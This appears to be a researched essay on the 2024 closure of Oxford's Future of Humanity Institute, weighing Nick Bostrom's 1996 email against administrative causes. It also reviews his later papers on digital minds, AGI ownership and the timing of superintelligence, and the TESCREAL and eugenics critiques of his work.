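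Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar who became a critic of its work, also blames Bostrom's leadership. She told Ough that he was autocratic and overrode signs that things were going wrong. She said his stubbornness might suit a philosopher, but not the head of an institute that had to deal with politics. Bostrom's admirers and critics thus describe him in rather similar ways. He protected his own thinking time and his researchers' time, and spent little of either on Oxford.

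### An institute that did not fit its faculty

Even a more diplomatic director would have had difficulty with the faculty. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, told Ough that the faculty's "currency" was well-cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI's was "cool ideas that could improve the world". Bostrom said the faculty was used to hiring someone to teach ancient philosophy and then, 40 years later, hiring a successor to teach the same subject. FHI wanted to recruit quickly and change topics when a more important one came up.

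Most of its staff were not philosophers either. Sandberg recalls it was almost impossible to hire senior people whose discipline belonged to another faculty. The mismatch grew after *Superintelligence*, when FHI attracted donors who attached fewer obligations to their money. FHI then had less reason to produce the kind of work its hosts valued.

The mismatch helps explain how the other problems compounded. FHI created more administrative work than its faculty could easily handle, and Bostrom did little to make the faculty more patient. When the faculty imposed restrictions, FHI's staff saw them as hostile and looked for ways around them. Toby Ord told colleagues after the closure that FHI's death had been "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. That seems right for the decline up to 2022, but it leaves open whether the email affected when FHI closed.

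### What Oxford said about the closure

Oxford's public statements gave no specific reason for the closure. The university told Ough that it regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research", and that after doing so "the decision was made" to close FHI. It did not say who made the decision. In a statement to Daily Nous, a blog about academic philosophy, Oxford called the decision "difficult" and thanked the research team. Both times it praised FHI's contribution and said that researchers elsewhere in the university were likely to continue working in the field. It did not mention the email, the freeze, effective altruism or any fault in FHI's management in either statement.

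The phrase "administrative headwinds" comes from FHI's own closing statement, which Ord posted on the institute's website. News readers may have taken the phrase for Oxford's explanation.

Bostrom told Ough that the university was more specific in private, where it cited a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage FHI. He also asked whether the email had anything to do with the decision, and the university told him it had not. Ough writes that Oxford has not contradicted this account.

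Bostrom has an obvious interest in this version, and nobody has published a letter or email that confirms it. Oxford also had reasons to give him that answer even if it was untrue. It had cleared him in August, so telling him in the spring that it was closing his institute over the same matter would have invited a dispute. But Sandberg's report independently supports the reason Bostrom was given. The faculty's capacity to hire people for FHI was already too small before anyone outside the Extropians list was talking about the email, and the record of that problem goes back several years, which makes it less likely that Oxford invented it as an excuse.

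Ough reports that within four months of the closure, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same Faculty of Philosophy, promising "big-picture thinking" about AI and human flourishing. This counts slightly against Oxford's explanation, since the faculty could find room for a new centre on a related subject, though with entirely different staff. A new lab may need far less administration than FHI did, so Oxford could still have been telling the truth about its capacity. But its difficulty was evidently with FHI in particular, whether because of the institute's size, conduct or reputation, and not with philosophers thinking about the future of AI.

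### How the email could have mattered

Émile Torres, who had found the email, suggested in the Guardian that it was the last straw for Oxford. The email cannot have caused the faculty's freeze on hiring and fundraising, or the losses that followed directly from it, because the freeze began about two years before Torres found the email and more than two years before Bostrom's apology. Torres's suggestion still fits this timeline, because a last straw comes on top of earlier problems. If Torres is right, the faculty might have tolerated FHI for longer, or let it recover, if Bostrom had not embarrassed the university.

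The most obvious way the email could have contributed to the closure is by damaging FHI's reputation. Both the university and the Faculty Board had publicly condemned what Bostrom wrote. An FHI alumnus told Ough that the controversy had "further" damaged the institute's reputation. In late 2023, a faculty member who already found FHI tiresome would have had one more reason to let its contracts lapse. This is plausible, but no one who took part in the decision has said it happened, and Torres was an outside observer. The August finding also removed the simplest ground for acting against FHI because of the email.

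FTX's collapse, which had tarnished FHI only two months before the apology, complicates any explanation based on reputation. If the faculty did come to see FHI as an embarrassment in 2023, it had two recent reasons, and nothing in the public record allows an outsider to separate them. The evidence that FTX influenced Oxford is no better than the evidence that the email did. Ough writes only that one can "imagine the disgruntlement" among the philosophers. FTX's fall may also have removed a possible source of money for an independent FHI, but FHI had millions unspent and a friendly major donor, so it probably had other ways to pay for independence.

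The suspension is a more concrete explanation than reputation for how the email could have contributed to the closure. Senior staff had been trying to rescue the institute, and Ough lists several of their plans. Under one, Bostrom would have remained head of research while a chief executive took over management. Others would have had FHI join one of Oxford's colleges or leave the university. Staff were also discussing a move to the Faculty of Physics.

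All of these plans needed a director who could negotiate them, or at least agree to them. Bostrom could do neither while he was suspended, and the university would not discuss the institute's future with anyone else. When he returned in August, at most a few months remained before the faculty decided against renewing the contracts. The email could therefore have deprived FHI of its last chance of rescue, even if nobody in the faculty held it against him.

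The Physics plan matters most here because it would have let FHI keep the Oxford name, which staff valued, while leaving the faculty that was restricting it. FHI staff suspected that the Faculty of Philosophy sabotaged the transfer, but Ough reports no direct evidence of this. The Faculty of Physics could also have lost interest in an institute whose director was under investigation for racism. However, Ough places the rescue attempts "throughout this era" and does not date the talks with Physics. The email played no part in their failure if they failed in 2021 or 2022, but it is a much more plausible cause of FHI's closure if they were still going well in January 2023.

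The affair may also have made Bostrom less willing to fight for the institute. A commenter in the discussion of Sandberg's report pointed out that a company, the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, was registered in August 2023, the month Oxford cleared him. Its director had worked at FHI or its neighbour, the Global Priorities Institute, and Bostrom's website listed him as its principal researcher by the time FHI closed. Somebody close to him was apparently preparing somewhere for him to work outside Oxford before the faculty decided on the contracts. That could have been a response to the suspension, or just a sensible precaution after three years of the freeze. Bostrom told Ough that the closure came as a relief.

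He also said that he had imagined the faculty would let FHI "bleed out", a slower end than the actual closure. The email may have hastened the closure, but so may the ordinary expiry of contracts, which forced the faculty either to renew them or to close the institute.

On this evidence, the email was probably not the main reason for the closure, and FHI would probably have closed or left Oxford within a few years without it. The suspension may well have brought the closure forward or made the institute harder to save. Torres could be right about the last straw, but that is a guess about what Oxford academics and administrators were thinking.

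### The comparison with the Global Priorities Institute

Oxford had a similar institute, the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), whose director had written no such email. GPI opened in 2018 to study how people can do the most good, which led its researchers to longtermism, existential risk and AI. It employed William MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism, and belonged to the same faculty as FHI, according to its job description *Senior Research Fellow in Economics*. If the faculty simply disliked longtermists or effective altruists, GPI should have been in trouble as well.

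For some time GPI seemed to do much better. Open Philanthropy recommended two further grants to it, worth £2.395 million in total, after its previous support in February 2023. The money was to cover operating costs and go through Oxford and the charity Effective Ventures. A longtermist institute in the Faculty of Philosophy could still attract money from a large donor after both the FTX scandal and Bostrom's apology, so FTX alone probably did not turn the faculty against every institute with such connections.

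GPI also fit in at Oxford more easily. Ough calls it less "zany" than FHI and "more academically legible". Its researchers published heavily in philosophy and economics journals, and it ran 20 academic workshops. The economics post was a four-year job in partnership with Oxford's Department of Economics, which shows that someone had found a way to employ non-philosophers through the faculty. FHI's contracts were usually shorter, and Sandberg describes the same sort of appointment as nearly impossible at senior level. So some of FHI's difficulties seem to have come from how it dealt with Oxford, not only from Oxford's rules.

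The comparison cannot isolate the effect of the email, because the two institutes also differed in size, management and style of research. GPI, which Ough used as an example of an institute that had survived the faculty's bureaucracy, has since closed too. It closed at the end of July 2025, less than 16 months after FHI, and gives no reason on its website.

GPI may have closed for its own reasons, such as funding or the departure of important staff, so its closure does not prove that the faculty had turned against both institutes. But the faculty lost both of its longtermist institutes in little more than a year, although only FHI's director had apologised for a racist email. Torres's supporters can therefore no longer argue that FHI closed after a scandal while GPI, which had none, stayed open.

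### The records that would settle the question

Most of the uncertainty is about decisions that Oxford must have recorded. The most useful records would be the faculty's minutes and correspondence from late 2023 on whether to renew FHI's contracts. If the people deciding discussed the email, the apology or the cost of the investigation, Bostrom's account is incomplete. If they discussed only staffing, space and administrative work, Torres's suggestion is much weaker, though people do not always write down their real reasons, particularly when a colleague's reputation is involved.

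The records behind the 2020 freeze would show what the faculty wanted from FHI and whether it ever set conditions for lifting the restrictions. If it did, and FHI was close to meeting them at the end of 2022, the email did more damage than the timeline suggests. Oxford's full August 2023 letter to Bostrom would show whether the university attached conditions to his return as director. Anyone can request these records under the Freedom of Information Act, although Oxford could withhold personal information about Bostrom and other staff.

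The correspondence between the Faculties of Physics and Philosophy would help show whether the suspicion of sabotage is right and whether the email ended the transfer. Even without the correspondence, former FHI staff who took part in the talks could say when the talks broke down.

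## What the suspension and closure changed in AI risk research

AI risk research depended much less on the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in January 2023 than it had five years earlier. The largest part of FHI's AI work had already left the institute, and former staff were working on AI at companies and new non-profits. The suspension and closure therefore mostly affected Bostrom and the small group that remained.

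### FHI's AI work by 2022

At its height, FHI worked on both the technical and political sides of AI risk. On the technical side, Sandberg lists research on how to isolate an AI system, interrupt it safely, and have it learn people's values from their behaviour. On the political side, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed AI experts, Jeffrey Ding examined China's AI capabilities, and Cullen O'Keefe and others proposed a "windfall clause" to spread the benefits of advanced AI widely instead of leaving them to private companies.

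AI governance research was already being done outside Oxford before Bostrom's position there was in question. Most of FHI's governance work left with Allan Dafoe's team in 2021, about a year before Émile Torres found the email. Sandberg writes that the team left to escape the faculty's restrictions, and that AI governance has since grown from a small group based mainly at FHI into a network of institutes around the world.

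Those still at FHI included Toby Ord, Sandberg and the AI researcher Lewis Hammond. A newer programme under Robert Long explored whether AI systems might be sentient, and what that would mean for ethics and policy. But the institute was publishing less about AI under its own name, and this slowdown began before the apology. FHI's *Archived Papers* includes a 2021 technical report by Eric Drexler on language for intelligent machines. Its three reports for 2022 are on happiness and on forecasting existential risk, and it has none for 2023. This is only a rough sign, because FHI researchers published most of their work elsewhere.

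### What the suspension stopped

FHI had no working director while Bostrom was suspended, but other people's research continued. In August 2023 Patrick Butlin, Long and colleagues published a lengthy report on AI consciousness that assessed existing AI systems against leading neuroscientific theories. They must have done much of the work during his suspension. FHI also helped run a workshop that year on whole brain emulation, the idea of copying a brain's structure into software.

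It is harder to know what projects people would have started if Bostrom had been there. FHI could rarely hire anyone by then, and Ough reports that its seminars were already tailing off in late 2022. His absence would have prevented more research if the institute had been free to begin new projects. The suspension probably hurt the attempts to rescue FHI more than it hurt the institute's work on AI.

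### Where the people and projects went

The table follows Ough's November 2024 account, except for Bostrom's own post, which comes from his CV. Some of the people listed had left long before the closure.

| Person or team | AI-related work at FHI | Later work |
|---|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Technical AI safety | Helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback; led alignment at OpenAI, then joined Anthropic |
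| Katja Grace | Surveys of AI experts | AI Impacts, which collects expert views on AI's future |
| Dafoe's team | AI governance | Centre for the Governance of AI |
| Stuart Armstrong | Technical AI safety | A start-up trying to build fundamentally safe AI |
| Eric Drexler | AI as a set of services | AI governance and strategy |
| Toby Ord | Existential risk | AI governance at the Oxford Martin School |
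| Anders Sandberg | Existential risk, brain emulation | The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research |
| Nick Bostrom | Director | Macrostrategy Research Initiative |

Most AI risk research could evidently continue elsewhere. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, became standard at AI companies without further help from FHI.

The closure did end a research environment that is difficult to recreate elsewhere. One former member told Sandberg that FHI had depended on the right people and a particular intellectual culture, and that no template could reproduce it. FHI had also trained newcomers through its two-year scholars' programme, but the faculty's freeze stopped the intake in late 2020. Sandberg thinks the institute could have achieved far more. If he is right, most of that loss comes from the years of restrictions. The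 email can account only for the work FHI would have done between April 2024 and the date it would have closed without the email.

Bostrom's Oxford professorship ended in 2024, and he lists his post since then as founder and principal researcher of the Macrostrategy Research Initiative, a non-profit. "Macrostrategy" is his word for the study of how present choices affect humanity's long-term outcomes. He still gets comments on his work from much the same circle. In a 2025 paper he thanks 26 people, including Sandberg, Ord and William MacAskill, and in a 2026 paper he thanks Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose resignation letter had criticised Bostrom's management of FHI.

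The suspension may not explain why his CV lists no paper dated 2023, since the CV also lists none for 2020 and he was finishing a book.

### Digital minds, *Deep Utopia* and the cosmic host

Bostrom had turned to digital minds before the scandal. In a 2021 chapter, he and Carl Shulman considered "super-beneficiaries", which would get far more well-being than a human from the same resources, and "super-patients", whose interests would matter more than a human's. If such minds are possible, giving resources to whoever benefits most, or whoever matters most, could leave people with very little. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Bostrom and Shulman gave a preliminary position on how humans and digital minds might live together. According to Sandberg, they cover consciousness, moral status, security, social stability and the danger of AI systems manipulating people.

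*Superintelligence* is mainly about protecting people from machines. The work on digital minds adds the possibility that people could wrong the machines. That makes the problem harder, because shutting down or altering a dangerous system might harm a being with interests of its own, but it is no reason to think the system less dangerous.

*Deep Utopia* came out on 27 March 2024, three weeks before FHI closed. In it Bostrom supposes that the development of superintelligence has gone well and asks what people would live for if technology could do everything they now need to do for themselves. He told Ough that "there has been no fundamental shift in my thinking", although some readers took the subject as a sign that he had become more optimistic. He said that when he wrote *Superintelligence*, it had seemed urgent to explore the risks but not to describe the benefits in detail, and that it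 now seemed time to "fill in that other part of the map".

This explanation is believable, because someone can describe a good outcome without thinking it likely. It is also Bostrom's own account, which he gave while promoting the book.

He departed further from the 2014 book in the draft *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), which is about whose norms a superintelligence ought to follow. Bostrom suggests that powerful beings may exist elsewhere in the cosmos, and that their preferences or agreements may amount to a set of norms. If so, people may have moral and self-interested reasons to build a superintelligence that respects those norms. He thinks it may be wrong and unwise to care only about the welfare of humans and other life on Earth, or to insist that human norms prevail at any cost.

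The argument depends on much that nobody can currently check. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, identifies assumptions about what would motivate an advanced AI, whether aliens are rational and inclined to expand, and whether very different minds would come to think alike. The essay also traces the idea to a 2022 paper by Bostrom as well as the 2024 one, so the scandal did not prompt it.

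In 2014 Bostrom worried that people would fail to give a superintelligence the goals they wanted. In the cosmic host paper he adds that they might succeed but have chosen bad goals. Someone who accepts this new argument still has just as much reason to fear a machine that ignores everybody's norms.

### Who should own artificial general intelligence

In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025), Bostrom turned to the more practical question of who should build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities or better. He proposes leaving it to companies that follow safety rules set by the host government and that people and governments worldwide can invest in. Some people instead want the United States to build it in a secret state programme like the Manhattan Project, and others want an international laboratory like CERN to build it.

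He gives three main reasons. Property law is old and well tested, so it may hold up better under strain than an institution invented for AGI. Wide ownership would give powerful people, including those in rival countries, a stake in preserving the arrangement and less reason to race against it. The proposal is also close to what already exists, which makes it easier to adopt if AGI arrives soon.

In his most detailed example, "AGI Corp" is an American company with shareholders around the world. A single foreign country might own up to 20% of it. The US government could still stop it from releasing unsafe products, but would promise not to nationalise it. The company would put some of its data centres abroad to make seizure harder.

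Bostrom defends the fairness of the investment model with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. He estimates that share ownership worldwide has a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92. A programme owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would score about 0.96, because Americans are only 4.2% of the world's population (1 − 0.042 ≈ 0.96). By this measure, the investment model is slightly less unequal, even before governments tax the profits.

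The comparison works better for money than for control. In the same example, Bostrom allows a class of founders' shares with 1,000 votes each, while ordinary shares have one. A few people could then control a company whose profits went to millions of people. He wants votes to be widely spread too, but the Gini figures don't show that votes would be.

Bostrom still treats misaligned AI as a possible cause of existential catastrophe in this paper. In 2014 he had warned that one project might get far enough ahead to impose its goals on the world. In one version of the model he describes here, governments deliberately help one company gain a big lead, and he relies on shareholders, law and regulators to restrain it. In another version, several companies compete, and he doesn't choose between the two. When he posted the paper on LessWrong, he called the model "basically the status quo" and wrote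 that he did not hold it with very high conviction.

### The case for not waiting too long

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper from early 2026, is the clearest test of the remark about "no fundamental shift". In it, Bostrom asks when people should launch superintelligence if they care only about those now alive. He was responding partly to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI. Bostrom replies that if nobody builds it, everyone will still die of disease and old age. He compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition.

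His simplest model has two options, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, he assumes, the average person has 40 years left. With it, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years (1 ÷ 0.0007). If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when:

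(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 97%

This figure comes almost entirely from the 1,400-year life expectancy. If superintelligence raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%.

Bostrom then allows for waiting while safety research lowers the risk. Let *p* be the starting risk, *r* the rate at which research reduces it, *m*₀ the yearly death rate before the launch (1 in 40) and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one (1 in 1,400). The best time to wait is:

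*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the result is negative, the model recommends launching at once. When research cuts the risk by 10% a year, the formula gives these answers:

| Starting risk that everyone dies | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 5% |
| 20% | 8 months | 19% |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 19% |

The risk at launch is the same in the last three rows because waiting always ends at the same point in the model. When the risk is 19%, another year of research would lower it by about two percentage points, but a person would have about the same chance of dying from something else that year and missing a launch that would have succeeded.

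Bostrom adds that the wait is usually longer if people value later years less than earlier ones or are reluctant to gamble with their lives. It is shorter if quality of life after the launch would be much better, or if the worst-off get extra weight, since old and sick people can't wait as long.

The most important change lets the speed of safety research vary. Bostrom expects it to be fastest just after developers have a system capable of AGI, because researchers could then study that system and use it to help them. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to reach that stage quickly and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

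In another version, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, and researchers test it repeatedly during the pause. The chance of failing each test equals the chance that the system would kill everyone, so a system with a 20% risk passes four times out of five. Even with such weak tests, using the results to decide works better than fixing a date in advance.

He is wary of pauses that come earlier or last longer, and lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. For example, it might push AI work into military programmes or less cooperative countries, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He prefers a leading developer to use up its own lead on precautions, though he notes that any lead is now only a few months.

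### Whether his position on AI risk changed

At first sight, Bostrom seems to have reversed his position. In the last sentence of *Superintelligence*, he called reducing existential risk our principal moral priority, "at least from an impersonal and secular perspective". In the paper, he was willing, on some assumptions, to accept a 19% risk of extinction. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) calls the paper "a striking evolution in his thinking". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, headed his summary in Import AI (2026) "so we should go for it".

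But *Astronomical Waste* took an impersonal view, counting all the people who might live in the future, whereas Bostrom's 2026 model in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* counts only existing people. He notes that even very long delays can be worthwhile when future people are included. In the LessWrong comments on the paper, he wrote that he would not argue that counting only existing people was correct, or that he endorsed it all things considered. He also says in the paper that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

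The argument was not new either. *Superintelligence* contains a short section headed "The person-affecting perspective favors speed", where "person-affecting" means concerned with people who already exist. Bostrom's 2005 story *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* describes people who have grown used to a dragon that eats thousands of them every day, as real people have grown used to death from ageing.

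Bostrom's emphasis has changed. *Superintelligence* (2014) was mostly about what could go wrong with superintelligence, while *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is mostly about what people would lose by waiting for it. He meant to include the impersonal analysis too, but wrote in a preamble to the LessWrong version that he had put it off to save space and might never do it. As a result, the paper gives detailed numbers for the side that favours speed and only mentions the other side. Its practical advice, "swift to harbor", is carefully qualified, but few people would have taken that advice from *Superintelligence*.

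So his 2024 remark holds up for his basic beliefs. He still thinks that superintelligence could kill everyone and that safety research is worth waiting for, at least for a while. The remark does not cover how he has since weighed speed against caution.

Nothing in the record connects this change of emphasis to the email or to the closure of FHI. The state of AI is a simpler explanation than either. By 2026 people were seriously proposing to ban AGI, which makes the harm from delaying it a more pressing question than it was in 2014. Bostrom may have moved away from arguments about future generations because critics had used the email against longtermism, but he still shows his drafts to leading longtermists, and *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* suggests that he isn't avoiding controversial ideas.

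The closure may have affected how Bostrom publishes. *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the investment paper and the timing paper are all working papers on his own website, and outside a university he has less reason to send such work to journals. But he had already released a working paper in 2022, while still at Oxford. Another reason for the short projects, according to Ough, is that Bostrom thinks AGI is coming soon and books take too long to write.

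## The critics' case that the email bears on the theory

Some critics treat the 1996 email as evidence about Bostrom's theory as well as about Bostrom himself. Their case contains four claims, which are easy to run together:

- Bostrom was prejudiced when he wrote the email, and may still be.
- He has a lasting interest in ranking people by intelligence, which also shows in his academic work.
- That interest shaped the idea of intelligence behind *Superintelligence*.
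- His argument about AI risk is therefore unsound, or serves bad ends.

A reader can accept the claim about prejudice and reject the one about AI risk, because each claim needs its own evidence. The claims later in the list have less evidence.

### "Eugenics on steroids"

Émile Torres's Truthdig essay of January 2023 is about longtermism and mentions AI risk only in passing. Torres wrote that a single statement shouldn't define someone's career, but that the email mattered as background to everything Bostrom had written since. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, had called longtermism "eugenics under a different name". Torres thought that description was too weak and called longtermism "eugenics on steroids". Torres argued that the old eugenicists wanted to improve the human stock, whereas longtermists would happily create a new population of "posthumans", radically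 enhanced or digital successors to humanity.

Torres based the charge on a claim that racist, classist and ableist attitudes are common among longtermists, and on a prediction that if powerful people in rich countries carried out the longtermist programme, the result would be much the same world as the eugenicists wanted. The January essay deals with attitudes, and much of its evidence is about people other than Bostrom. Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Julian Savulescu, for example, had used figures from *The Bell Curve* to link IQ with poverty and crime. Eliezer Yudkowsky had once answered a request to design a eugenics programme, though Torres accepts that this was a fictional exercise. Torres also says that not every longtermist holds such views. We can learn about a movement's culture from this kind of evidence, but little about how Bostrom reasons.

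Gebru and Torres extended the argument to AI in a 2024 paper on the "TESCREAL bundle" in the journal First Monday. The acronym stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In the transcript of a live event, Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, Torres says the two coined the term because listing all the movements each influential person belonged to had become unmanageable. Torres gives Bostrom as an example and calls him a "neo-eugenicist".

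*The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, summarises the thesis that the values behind much of the drive to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics tradition. Jaiswal (2025) gives a longer summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, dividing the history into two waves. First-wave eugenicists, following Francis Galton, tried to control who had children. The second wave began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering and biotechnology seemed to offer improvements within one generation. Transhumanism links the two because eugenicists developed it, among them the biologist Julian Huxley, president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962.

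The Extropians list is only part of this history. According to Globaia's digest of their paper, Gebru and Torres cite 1996 messages in which leading figures ranked races by intelligence, and later examples of a preoccupation with IQ.

Gebru and Torres agree with Bostrom that AGI projects are dangerous, but disagree with him about why and about what people should do instead. They argue that nobody can properly test a system with no defined purpose, so trying to build AGI is unsafe, and that engineers should build systems with specific uses. They also argue that talk of existential risk lets companies pose as humanity's protectors while avoiding responsibility for the harm their products already do.

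Gebru used the email more directly when the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio wrote about "rogue AI" and cited Bostrom. She wrote that Bengio had decided to "FULLY align himself" with the TESCREAL bundle, and quoted the email to show readers what sort of person AI's famous "godfathers" were promoting. People of Color in Tech reported her criticism in May 2023 in *Tech Elite's AI Ideologies Have Racist Foundations, Say AI Ethicists*.

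This complaint comes closest to using the email against the AI risk argument itself. It may be a fair objection to whose work Bengio chose to feature, but it doesn't address his reasons for worrying. Miles Brundage had collected critics' technical doubts about *Superintelligence* in 2015, including Bengio's, so Bengio had not simply taken Bostrom's word for the risk.

### Bostrom on heredity and intelligence after 1996

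The email is good evidence of what Bostrom was willing to assert at 23, but the apology leaves his present view of group averages unclear. Torres tries to infer that view from Bostrom's later publications.

The passage that critics cite most comes from an entry titled "'Dysgenic' pressures" in *Existential Risks*, Bostrom's 2002 paper cataloguing such risks. Eugenicists used "dysgenic", the opposite of "eugenic", for trends they thought were making a population's inherited traits worse. An article in Seen & Unseen quotes Huxley using the word this way in 1962. In the entry, Bostrom suggests that an advanced society may depend on having enough intellectually talented people. He writes that people with more intellectual achievement seem to have fewer children in some places, and that over a long period humans might evolve to be "less brainy but more fertile".

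Torres quotes the passage only up to that point. Bostrom goes on to say that IQ scores have risen dramatically over the past century (the Flynn effect), although it isn't settled whether this reflects real gains in ability. He adds that genetic engineering will soon let parents choose genes that correlate with intellectual capacity, health and long life. He also thinks evolution is so slow that other developments will make the issue "moot". The entry belongs to a group of scenarios in which humanity survives but never reaches a posthuman stage. Bostrom considers this group much less likely than sudden disasters and says it should not dominate people's thinking.

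A reader of Torres's essay would probably conclude that Bostrom seriously feared being outbred by less intelligent people, but he had raised the possibility and mostly dismissed it. Others have made similar complaints about Torres. *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that after Bostrom distinguished an existential catastrophe from a "mere" collapse of civilisation, he immediately suggested that people should perhaps see both as unimaginably bad.

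However, some of the missing sentences do not help Bostrom. One of his reasons for not worrying was that parents would soon be able to select for intelligence. He evidently agreed with the eugenicists that a decline in inherited intelligence would be a loss, though his remedy was parental choice rather than state control over who had children.

Torres also sees a racial meaning in the passage, because white people had fewer children than other groups at the time. Bostrom doesn't mention race there, and the correlation he describes could hold within any population. The email makes Torres's reading more plausible, but nothing in the passage confirms it.

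Torres's better evidence is a book chapter by Bostrom and Sandberg, which Torres dates to 2017. Bostrom and Sandberg wrote that IQ correlates negatively with fertility in many modern societies and cited three papers from the 1970s and 1980s. In one, researchers compared Black and white people's vocabulary scores and reported that non-white people had more children and lower test scores. Citing a paper for one finding doesn't commit anyone to the rest of it, but Bostrom had clearly returned to the subject long after 1996, and with a source that treated race, intelligence and fertility together.

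However, Bostrom's paper *Transhumanist Values* called racism unacceptable, and the World Transhumanist Association's FAQ, which he mostly wrote, rejected the "racialist and classist assumptions" of earlier eugenics. Torres quotes both statements and argues that the transhumanist movement has not lived up to them.

Bostrom also discusses genetic selection in *Superintelligence*, as one of the routes to superintelligence besides AI. He and Carl Shulman had examined its most ambitious version, iterated embryo selection, in a 2014 paper. An Effective Altruism Forum page describes the method as repeated cycles of sequencing and selecting embryos in the laboratory. Scientists would derive eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the chosen embryos, use these to make new embryos, and select again. Many generations of selection would take a fraction of the time a person needs to grow up. The main technical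 obstacle is deriving the eggs and sperm. Torres cites the paper's estimate that ten rounds might raise IQ by up to 130 points.

Bostrom and Shulman extended the IQ scale far beyond what it can measure. IQ tests compare people with one another, and one standard deviation is 15 points, so 130 points is 8.7 standard deviations. On a normal curve, fewer than one person in 100 quadrillion would score that far above the average. *Longtermism and Eugenics*, Torres's follow-up primer in Truthdig, puts the number of people who have ever lived at only about 117 billion. Nobody could calibrate a test for such a score, and it's unclear what abilities someone with that score would have.

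Still, the pages on embryo selection are easy to separate from the argument about AI. If selection never works or every country bans it, the reasons to expect trouble from AI stay the same. At most, selection could produce cleverer scientists, who might build AI sooner.

Torres is therefore right that Bostrom has had a lasting interest in heredity and intelligence. He published on it openly for years, and the Center for Genetics and Society's *The transhumanist philosopher, Silicon Valley money, and lab-made gametes* connects the email with his advocacy of human enhancement. Outside the email, the evidence that he wanted to rank people, and races in particular, is much weaker. His published arguments are mostly about raising people's abilities above their present level, which someone can favour without thinking one group is superior to another.

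### The idea of intelligence in *Superintelligence*

A contested view of human intelligence could affect a theory about machines even if the theorist had no bad motives. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) explains how by describing intelligence as a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates. Calling behaviour intelligent partly means calling it desirable, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which abilities are worth having.

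They also review criticisms of *g*, a general factor that psychologists infer because people who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others. Stereotypes and teachers' expectations affect some groups' test results more than others'. Factor analysis, the statistical technique used to identify *g*, can show that a single common cause would fit the scores, but it can't rule out other causes that would fit equally well. The psychologist Edwin Boring complained in 1923 that intelligence had become whatever the tests tested.

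Definitions of AGI involve similar choices. OpenAI's definition refers to "economically valuable work", which leaves out much that people value. Other researchers want a machine to pass Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's test of entering an ordinary American home and making coffee. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues think nobody can avoid such choices, but people should admit to making them.

Bostrom's own definitions, which refer to performance across domains and the ability to achieve goals, do not depend on IQ. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), which tries to refute the book on technical grounds, notes that he accepts people, emulated brains, computers and even governments, which can't take IQ tests, as possible intelligent systems.

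Another complaint in the same paper is that Bostrom never defines intelligence in a quantifiable way. This is a problem for his growth formula, which treats intelligence as a single quantity. If human test scores rise and fall together for many separate reasons, there may be no single capacity for a machine to increase. Robin Hanson made much the same objection.

A defender could reply that the feedback loop requires only skill at improving AI, which researchers can measure without assuming anything about *g*. But this reply weakens the conclusion, because a machine that is brilliant at AI research might be much worse at persuasion or military strategy. Bostrom then needs another reason to think it would acquire those skills too.

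The book's concept of intelligence does include a contested assumption, but that assumption did not come from Bostrom's interest in IQ. El Louadi (2025) recounts in *Humanity in the Age of AI* that in 1965, eight years before Bostrom was born, the mathematician I. J. Good described both the feedback loop and a machine far more intelligent than people "in all respects".

Gebru said at the Truthdig event that there have always been eugenicist undertones in AI research, which is a possible answer to this. But if the whole field inherited its concept of intelligence from eugenicists, so did the AI researchers who consider Bostrom's fears absurd. The history would be a reason to examine everyone's assumptions, and the email would add very little to that reason.

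### When the origin of an argument matters

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false only by its source. Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, which researchers now use to look for racial bias in medicine and hiring. His beliefs help explain what he wanted to measure, but they don't make a correctly calculated correlation wrong.

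Torres's own description of the TESCREAL movements provides another reason not to judge the AI risk argument by its ancestry. Torres divides their members into "doomers", who think AGI will probably kill everyone, and accelerationists, who think it probably won't. Both groups, in Torres's view, want nearly the same technological utopia. If they share an origin and disagree about the danger, the origin can't show which of them is right. (Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label tells readers anything at all.)

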